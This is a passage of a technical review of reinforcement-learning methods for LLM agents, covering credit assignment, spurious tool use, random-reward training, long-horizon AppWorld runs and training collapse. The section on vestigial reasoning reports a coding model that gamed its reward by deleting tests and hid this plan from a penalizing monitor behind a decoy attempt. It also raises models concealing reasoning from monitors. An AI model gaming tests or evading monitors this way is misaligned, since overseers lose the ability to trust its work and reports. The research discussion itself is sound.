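| Rare for how certain the model is (TACO) | 31.7% |
| Rare, however certain the model is | 29.8% |
| Same rule as TACO, but with all their credit removed | 29.1% |
| Chosen by entropy alone | 28.5% |
| Chosen at random, same number and strength | 27.0% |

The random version is the important control because it shows that reducing credit helps only if the right tokens lose it. When training ran twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

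Undeserved credit is a plausible explanation for these gains, but there are others. Very improbable tokens also have large gradient terms, so they can destabilize training even when they are not errors. Two earlier methods that target these large updates averaged 29.6% and 29.3% with the same model, which suggests that stability accounts for part of TACO's gain. The comparison also uses test scores and does not measure how often the trained models still write flawed tokens.

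### Gibberish that increases late in training

*CWM* (2025) offers a closer match to the mechanism. It describes how Meta trained its Code World Model, a large coding agent that can take up to 128 turns to fix a software problem. The developers report that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training. It can become more common later, after some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. They saw this increase especially on the software tasks.

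To remedy this, the developers discarded every attempt that contained one of the vocabulary's rarer tokens if the model had given that token a probability below about one in a million. They report that this filter stopped any further increase in gibberish.

That result gives some support to their explanation. The filter discards both failed and successful attempts, so it removes both the penalties and the rewards for gibberish. If the penalties had been the stronger influence, removing both should have made gibberish more common. But the filter also removes large updates from very improbable tokens, which might have caused the increase in another way.

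The evidence is observational. The developers mention the increase in a few sentences about the training method and give no measured rate or controlled comparison of causes. The reward also had three values instead of two: 1 for passing all the hidden tests, 0 for a failed attempt whose code was similar enough to the reference solution, and −1 for any other failure.

The same team found that the model still tended to make editing mistakes after reinforcement learning. They say they reduced this and other leftover biases by having the model imitate successful attempts that contained no tool errors. An agent that makes a bad edit and then repairs it can still pass the tests, and the reward gives the bad edit and the repair the same credit.

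### Needless tool calls triggered by a cue

A useless action can also become more common because the training data link it to success. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, created such a link on purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. In each run, they added a short text cue to every factual question. The reward depended only on the final answer.

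They then added the cue to mathematics problems, for which searching the web is useless. The table shows how often the agent searched with and without the cue, on a set of difficult problems called DeepMath and on the school-level problems of GSM8K:

| Cue used in training | DeepMath, with / without | GSM8K, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| A tag that looks like a web index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
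| An instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| A tag reading "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The web-index cue increased needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. A reward for correct answers therefore gave the agent little incentive to stop searching needlessly. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the cue's effect almost disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

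The habit formed only under certain conditions. Adding programming cues to the mathematics problems did not lead to a comparable rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. During the 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed in mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since adding programming cues to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

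This experiment was controlled but used only one random seed per run, and it demonstrates a mechanism other than luck. Search did help in the episodes that contained the cue. The agent learned the right action but connected it with the wrong feature of the situation. More training episodes of the same kind would not break that connection, because the cue appears with search in all of them.

A connection that arises by chance would usually be much weaker. The researchers varied the share of examples with the answer-tag instruction that were search tasks. Needless searches on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points when the share was 80%, but did not rise when it was 70%. In a balanced set of 1,000 questions, a common phrase will almost never reach 80% by chance. But if a phrase occurs in only five questions, there is about a 19% chance that at least four of them are factual. It is unknown whether five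 questions are enough for a model to learn the habit.

### Vestigial reasoning and its rivals

Models trained with outcome rewards sometimes write reasoning that seems unrelated to their answers or is barely readable. An online essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, proposes that much of this text is left over from earlier in training. In this account, a pattern of reasoning happened to accompany correct answers early on, so training reinforced it. The model later learned to find the answer without it, but kept writing the text because the reward didn't discourage it.

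The essay's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases, often without mentioning nationality in its reasoning. When the experimenter forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a decision.

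If approvals and rejections are equally common, guessing is right half the time, so accuracies of 73.6% and 81.3% mean that the model knew the answer without its reasoning in roughly 47% and 63% of cases. This supports a weaker claim than the essay's conclusion that the model can do without its reasoning most of the time. The essay attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format, but removing the reasoning may also have contributed.

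Related experiments with other hidden rules fit the hypothesis better. After training, the model mentioned the relevant fact, such as an applicant's income, more often if mentioning it had correlated with correct decisions before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. We would expect this if training reinforces whatever accompanies success, although it doesn't show that the text was useless.

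The essay also applies the idea to an OpenAI experiment with a coding model that could earn its reward by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalized any mention of this plan, the model wrote a long apparent attempt at the real problem and then deleted the tests anyway. The essay's explanation, which it presents as speculation, is that such attempts used to come before a deletion and nothing ever discouraged them.

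Odd text has several other possible explanations. The strange words could be a compact private language that helps the model reason. Even if the text is meaningless, it could help the model move away from a stuck line of thought. The model could be hiding its reasoning from a monitor, or its language could be drifting at random because only the final answer affects the reward. Training might also have damaged the model's ability to write coherently.

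Experiments could separate some of these explanations. If the odd text is a useful private language, deleting it should make answers worse, and attempts that contain it should do better than equally long readable attempts at the same question. If it is left over from lucky episodes, deleting it should do little harm, and models trained from different random seeds should develop different quirks. The deletion test is harder to interpret if a model has come to rely on text that began as an accident.

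The vestigial explanation is therefore still a conjecture, and whether it applies also depends on how a model is trained. A commenter on the essay argued that a length penalty would remove most useless text. The essay's writer agreed that it probably would, but warned that it might encourage the model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words.

### Training on random rewards

All of the examples so far use a reward that carries some information about the task. Random-reward training can improve a model's scores even though a coin toss decides whether each answer gets 1 or 0, which makes a wrong answer as likely to be rewarded as a right one.

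Without limits on the size of updates, the average effect of random rewards is exactly zero for every token. Each update still changes the model, but in a random direction. Researchers disagree about how training on random rewards can raise scores.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early findings on training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues reported that it produced large gains for Qwen's mathematics models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but not for several other model families. Shao's group attributed the gains to clipping, which limits how far an update may move a probability. Clipping leaves likely tokens more room to rise than rare ones, so random rewards could strengthen what the model already tends to do. Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems and that training brought out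 memorized answers. Oertell and colleagues argued that the gains came from details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards sometimes made models worse.

Chen and colleagues dispute the first two explanations. Their mathematical bounds indicate that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. Clipping does lower entropy, but they found that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better scores. This is consistent with the short-lived gains from rewarding confidence alone. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of the Qwen mathematics models can't be the only explanation.

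Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This would explain why stronger models are harmed less, but it does not by itself explain why a model would improve.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the answers is enough to explain the gains. They took two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Both checkpoints then trained on identical sets of saved answers with identical random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs of 500 updates, tested on newly generated arithmetic word problems:

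| Answers written by | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

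The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and the same coin tosses, so the difference must come from the model. Mao and colleagues attribute it to dormant ability, meaning skills the model has but does not yet use reliably. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were new.

The best scores overstate the usual gain. In the second row, the run that reached 80% accounts for almost all of the average gain, and the other 15 runs improved by less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the right answers, even though training does not. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing a run.

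In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a certain format. Training on these prompts with random rewards raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Since the prompts that kept the instruction contained no actual problems, part of the gain probably came from following instructions more reliably rather than from learning new mathematics.

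Dormant ability is thus the best-supported of the three explanations for the OLMo results, but it mainly explains which models can improve, rather than how they improve. Clipping and falling entropy may still affect which behaviours random updates strengthen.

### A wrong reward and misplaced credit

Random rewards are easy to confuse with spurious credit, because both can reinforce useless actions. The difference shows in the average update, here for the coin-flip task:

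| Reward | Average push on the decisive choice | Average push on the other choices | Effect of a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but credited to every action | Towards the right option | Zero | The right choice stands out more clearly |
| Decided by a coin toss | Zero | Zero | The whole update shrinks towards zero |
| From a test that accepts the wrong choice | Towards the wrong option | Zero | The agent learns the wrong choice more reliably |

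Better credit assignment helps only in the first case. If the test is faulty, it would help the agent find the exact action that exploits the fault. If a cue triggers needless searches, the agent needs a different remedy, such as training examples where the cue appears and searching is useless, or a penalty for each needless search.

The gains from random rewards therefore don't show that misplaced credit is harmless, but random rewards are a useful control for other training methods. If a model improves as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the improvement is not evidence that it learned from being told which answers were right.

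## Reports from long training runs

Several teams have trained agents on tasks of 40 turns or more with little feedback besides a reward at the end. The successful runs started from models that already passed some tasks, and included enough attempts at the same task to produce both successes and failures. In other runs, training collapsed, or it stayed stable but the model learned nothing. Most reports describe a single run per setting, so they are better evidence that a method can work than of why it works.

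### Two successes on AppWorld

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps. The agent writes Python code and sees what it returns, over dozens of turns. Hidden tests then check the final state of the apps. AppWorld has 90 training tasks, grouped into scenarios of three tasks each.

LOOP, a method from *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), was an early success. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 24 of the 30 training scenarios and left out the hardest tasks. The agent made six attempts at each task, of up to 40 turns each. The reward came only at the end of each attempt and was the fraction of tests passed, rather than a strict pass or fail.

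LOOP subtracts from each attempt's reward the average reward of the other five. If all six attempts fail, but two pass 40% of the tests, two pass 50% and two pass 60%, a pass-or-fail reward would produce no update. LOOP gives the best two attempts an advantage of +0.12 and the worst two −0.12. The trained agent completed 72.6% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 47.2% of a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps.

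Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, went back to a strict pass-or-fail reward. They argue that outcome rewards seem inadequate on long tasks mainly because trainers make too few attempts at each one. When an agent passes 5% of its attempts, a group of 8 contains both a success and a failure only 34% of the time, but a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. For a task with a low success rate p, the group size that gives a mixed result with probability τ is about

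n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

In training with CANOPY, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 32 attempts at each of the 90 training tasks before every update, or 2,880 per update. Each batch was used for only one update. A weak KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. After 90 updates, its score on the normal test had risen from 22.8% to 79.5%, averaged over four evaluations with a limit of 50 turns.

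The headline score of 86.9% comes from a single evaluation that allowed 100 turns and almost twice as many tokens. Under those limits, the trained model averaged 83.2% over four evaluations, and the untrained model averaged 32.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from training, and a few points come from the larger limits and luck.

Pu and colleagues also claim that training taught the model to do things it could not do before, because the trained model scores higher with one attempt than the untrained model does with the best of four (58.9%). Four attempts are too few to settle this, since a model that can solve a task 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time.

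### What mattered in CANOPY

To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, Pu and colleagues retrained the model from the beginning with one setting changed each time. The scores are averages over four evaluations with the 50-turn limit:

| Change to the recipe | Normal test | Entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.217 |
| Reward is the fraction of tests passed | 77.7% | 0.194 |
| Long and short attempts have equal total weight | 74.1% | 0.140 |
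| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch, each on half of it | 62.1% | 0.036 |

The result for 8 attempts per task fits the argument about mixed groups, but that run also had only a quarter of the data. Training with 8 attempts per task for four times as many updates would separate the effect of group size from that of the total number of attempts. Pu and colleagues did not run this comparison, which they call the most important open check on their claim.

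Another reason for caution is that the argument about mixed groups doesn't directly address performance on unseen tasks, which accounts for much of the 16-point gap. In every variant, including the one with 8 attempts, the agent ended up passing more than 93% of its attempts on the training tasks, so the smaller groups still provided enough signal to learn most of the training set.

The large drop from splitting each batch in two is also hard to interpret. The change doubles the number of updates and halves the data behind each one, and the second update uses attempts from a slightly older policy. Pu and colleagues say they can't tell which of these caused the drop.

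The effect of the KL penalty is surprising because its strength was only 0.0001. The formula for the best policy under a penalty implies that one this weak should barely change where training ends. It may still matter during training, because the rewards produce very small updates once nearly every attempt passes, and a slight pull towards the starting model could then make a difference.

Changing the reward made the least difference. Replacing pass or fail with the fraction of tests passed lowered the score by 1.8 points, and evaluation noise can account for about one point of that. Partial credit was not necessary here, with 32 attempts per task. Nobody has run the same comparison with LOOP's six attempts, where partial credit should help more.

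The reliability of the test environment had a larger effect than any row in the table. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before Pu and colleagues repaired their AppWorld server, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. If the server crashes during a good attempt, the agent gets a reward of 0, and training makes its correct actions less likely. CANOPY therefore removes such attempts before it calculates the group's average. If the agent's own code runs forever or uses up the memory, the attempt still counts as a failure.

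*Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent with a reward of 1 or 0 and leaves out attempts that fail because of server errors, run too long or reach the turn limit. This keeps training stable, but the agent gets no penalty for searching until its turns run out.

The approach also worked on software repair. Pu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 5,639 bugs, with 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks per update and up to 80 turns per attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, its score rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward was pass or fail, except that an attempt that produced no usable patch got −0.2 instead of 0. The training set contained nothing from the repositories in the test.

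### How a run collapses

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, describe how this kind of training can fail. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games. Bandit is a single choice with a noisy reward, Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Frozen Lake is a game in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of 8 starting positions, with at most 5 turns per attempt. The reward was the episode's total, minus 0.1 for badly formatted responses.

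The agents improved at first and then collapsed in most of the games. In Bandit, they initially reasoned in various ways about what the options might mean, but later repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training reinforces a phrasing that has earned rewards until the agent produces little else, and its new attempts then contain nothing different to learn from.

They tracked four quantities: the spread of rewards within a group, the entropy of the responses, the average reward and the length of the gradient. The reward figures below are from PPO runs:

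| Game | Reward spread falls | Average reward falls | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Step 40 | Step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest near step 70 | After its peak at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Near step 10 | Near step 10 | Step 110 |

In two games, the spread shrank about 50 steps before the collapse, but in Sokoban it gave no warning. Entropy fell steadily in runs that went well, but often rose suddenly or swung erratically when a run collapsed. Once the gradient spiked, a run was unlikely to recover.

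A shrinking spread is an ambiguous sign, however. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of S, the spread is √(S(1 − S)), so it also shrinks as an agent gets close to passing every time. In Frozen Lake, it fell while the agent's performance was near its peak.

When the reward isn't strictly pass or fail, similar rewards can themselves do harm, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts get 1 and the last gets 0.9 for bad formatting. That attempt then has an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had been the only one to fail the task. So as the agent masters a task, trivial differences in reward can produce updates as large as those that important differences produced earlier. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this contributed to the collapses.

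The games last at most 5 turns, so collapse doesn't require long episodes. CANOPY's run without the KL penalty followed a similar course with episodes of about 40 turns. It kept pace with the full recipe for the first half of training. After about step 70 its entropy collapsed, and its score on held-out tasks stalled at 81.6% while the full recipe went on to reach 87.3%. By step 90 its gradient norm was more than a million times the full recipe's. Its success rate on the training tasks was still 98%, so the problem wasn't visible from the training reward alone.

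Verma, whose search agent lost its entropy at step 30, reports a starker example of a misleading training reward, which rose for 1,302 steps in one run while accuracy fell. Small tests can mislead too. A ranking based on 36 questions changed when Verma expanded the test to 500.

Training can also fail without collapsing. Verma's first attempt to train an agent on SWE-bench collapsed. Later versions were stable, but the agent still didn't learn, and Verma concluded that a 14-billion-parameter model could not fix bugs that require working through a whole repository. Verma's next step was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and a stronger model provides a target for every token. This gives far more information per attempt than a single pass or fail.

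Model size alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the model that Pu and colleagues trained on software repair was smaller. But their model was newer and already fixed 31% of the bugs before training, and they had 64 GPUs, while Verma had one or a few. If the success rate stays flat, Verma advises first checking whether the agent can reach a solution at all.

### Getting successes and failures into the same batch

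Trainers have several ways to make mixed groups more common. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, discards the groups that teach nothing:

1. Make a group of attempts at each task.
2. Discard the group if all its attempts pass or all fail.
3. Sample more tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups.
4. Update the policy on that batch.

Every update then uses the same number of useful groups, even when most tasks have become too easy. But refilling the batch takes extra attempts. With groups of 8 and a success rate of 5%, it takes about three groups on average to find one with both passes and failures. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts.

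Wang and colleagues tested a similar filter that keeps only the tasks with the widest spread of rewards. Without it, PPO on Frozen Lake stayed stable for 100 steps and then collapsed. Keeping the top 75% of tasks extended the stable period to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less, possibly because it already makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal, while PPO still makes one whenever its critic's prediction is wrong.

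Filtering doesn't help if the agent never succeeds, so most teams begin with a model that sometimes does. Raising the success rate from 1% to 20% before reinforcement learning raises the share of 8-attempt groups with both successes and failures from 8% to 83%. Teams usually do this by having the model imitate successful attempts. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems using Python. At first it scored only 14.6% on the 2025 AIME with Python, although it scored 85.0% without it. Imitating another model's solutions raised the score with Python to 80.4% before reinforcement learning began.

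CANOPY shows that imitation isn't always necessary, since its starting model already passed about a fifth of AppWorld's normal test tasks.

More attempts per update also help, as the batch-size experiments with terminal agents showed, but generating them takes most of the compute used in training. CANOPY's AppWorld run made 259,200 attempts and took about 2,690 GPU-hours. In a SWE-bench experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, *PEARL* (2026) found that generating attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs for generating as for training.

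### Ordering tasks from easy to hard

LOOP avoided the hardest tasks, while CANOPY kept them and lost 6 points when it dropped them. These choices are compatible because the two used different numbers of attempts per task. With LOOP's six attempts, the hardest tasks rarely produce a full success. With CANOPY's 32, they are the last tasks the agent still sometimes fails, so they continue to provide a training signal after the easier ones no longer do.

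A trainer can also make a single task easier by starting it close to the end. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, take one successful example of each task and proceed as follows:

1. Put the agent in a situation near the end of the example and train it until it reliably finishes from there.
2. Move the starting point a few actions back and train again.
3. Once the agent can complete most tasks from their true beginning, train it on situations that it reaches by itself.

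The no-mistakes task shows why this should work. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of 50 steps right passes 0.5% of its attempts. If it starts ten steps from the end, it passes 35%. Suppose it trains there until it gets each of those ten steps right 99% of the time, then moves back another ten. It now passes 32% of its attempts. If it keeps moving back this way, it passes 23% at the start of the fifth and last stage, when it first attempts the whole task, compared with 0.5% without the earlier stages.

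Du and colleagues also divide up the credit at each stage. The agent tries several short openings, then several endings from the situation each opening leads to. If the endings succeed three times in four after one opening and once in four after another, the openings get credits of +0.25 and −0.25. The method then compares each ending only with the others from the same situation.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the method scored 90.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Du and colleagues compare these scores with the GRPO scores in the GiGPO paper (72.8% and 77.6%), so the gap may partly reflect differences in training setup. An earlier method that also moves the starting point backwards scored 83.0% with the smaller model, so the backward order probably accounts for only part of the gain. The approach needs a successful example of every training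 task and an environment that can restart from the middle of a task.

### One attempt per task, with a critic

Groups cause a problem when episodes vary greatly in length, because GRPO can't use any attempt in a group until the slowest one finishes. If one attempt in ten takes over an hour, a group of 8 takes more than an hour 57% of the time. Many systems now train asynchronously, with some GPUs generating attempts while others update the policy, so the policy keeps changing during the wait and the finished attempts go out of date.

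Hou and colleagues make only one attempt at each task and use it as soon as it finishes. A batch of 128 attempts then covers 128 tasks, compared with 16 tasks in their GRPO runs. With no group to average over, the baseline has to come from a critic, and they took several measures to make it accurate:

- They trained the critic on a large set of attempts before reinforcement learning began.
- They updated it twice for every update of the policy.
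- They froze its attention layers, where most of the instability arose.
- They compared its prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next, skipping the tool output in between.

They also excluded any token whose probability had changed too much since the agent generated it. In the coding runs, they excluded tokens whose probability had fallen below one fifth of its original value or risen above four times that value.

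Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but adding this last rule kept training stable. The new method, SAO, performed about as well as GRPO with the rule for the first 400 steps and better after that. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent had up to 300 turns, the starting model solved 23.0% of the bugs, GRPO with the rule solved 27.0% and SAO solved 29.8%. SAO's lead over GRPO with the rule is 14 bugs out of 500, and Hou and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

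The evidence for the critic is stronger in mathematics. When the average of the last eight rewards on the same problem replaced the critic, the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 97.3% to 79.8%, slightly below its level before reinforcement learning. Training on single attempts therefore depends heavily on a good critic. The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because SAO's batches were also more varied and its attempts were more up to date.

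### What developers publish

Published recipes differ widely in how they divide up a batch:

| Run | Tasks × attempts per batch | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| LOOP, AppWorld | 6 attempts per task | 40 |
| CANOPY, AppWorld | 90 × 32 | 50 |
| CANOPY, software repair | 64 × 16 | 80 |
| SAO, software repair | 128 × 1 | 300 |
| RAGEN, small games | 8 × 16 | 5 |

*Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, also allows 300 turns on coding tasks and adds a time limit of one hour.

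Developers of the largest open models tend to describe their training in general terms. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers trained agents for the previous model, GLM-4.5, through repeated self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and supervision from outcomes. For GLM-5, they switched to asynchronous reinforcement learning on long tasks. Hou and colleagues report that the training of GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, included SAO. But their published comparisons all use the 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much SAO contributed to the larger one.

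Comparing one developer's results with another's doesn't fill this gap. CANOPY scored higher than LOOP with a model less than half the size, but the model was also newer, and the two methods differ in reward, group size, choice of tasks and turn limit. Developers also usually test their own models, and they seldom publish failed runs. Verma describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked, so a recipe that succeeds one time in five could look dependable.

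Closed laboratories disclose even less about how they train their models. Pu and colleagues list a score of 83.9% on AppWorld's normal test for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, run in a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The team that tested the model did not train it on the benchmark. Such models can clearly complete tasks that take dozens of turns. But the score could equally be the result of pass-or-fail rewards on a huge scale, rewards for single steps, imitation of expert work, or a mixture of these.
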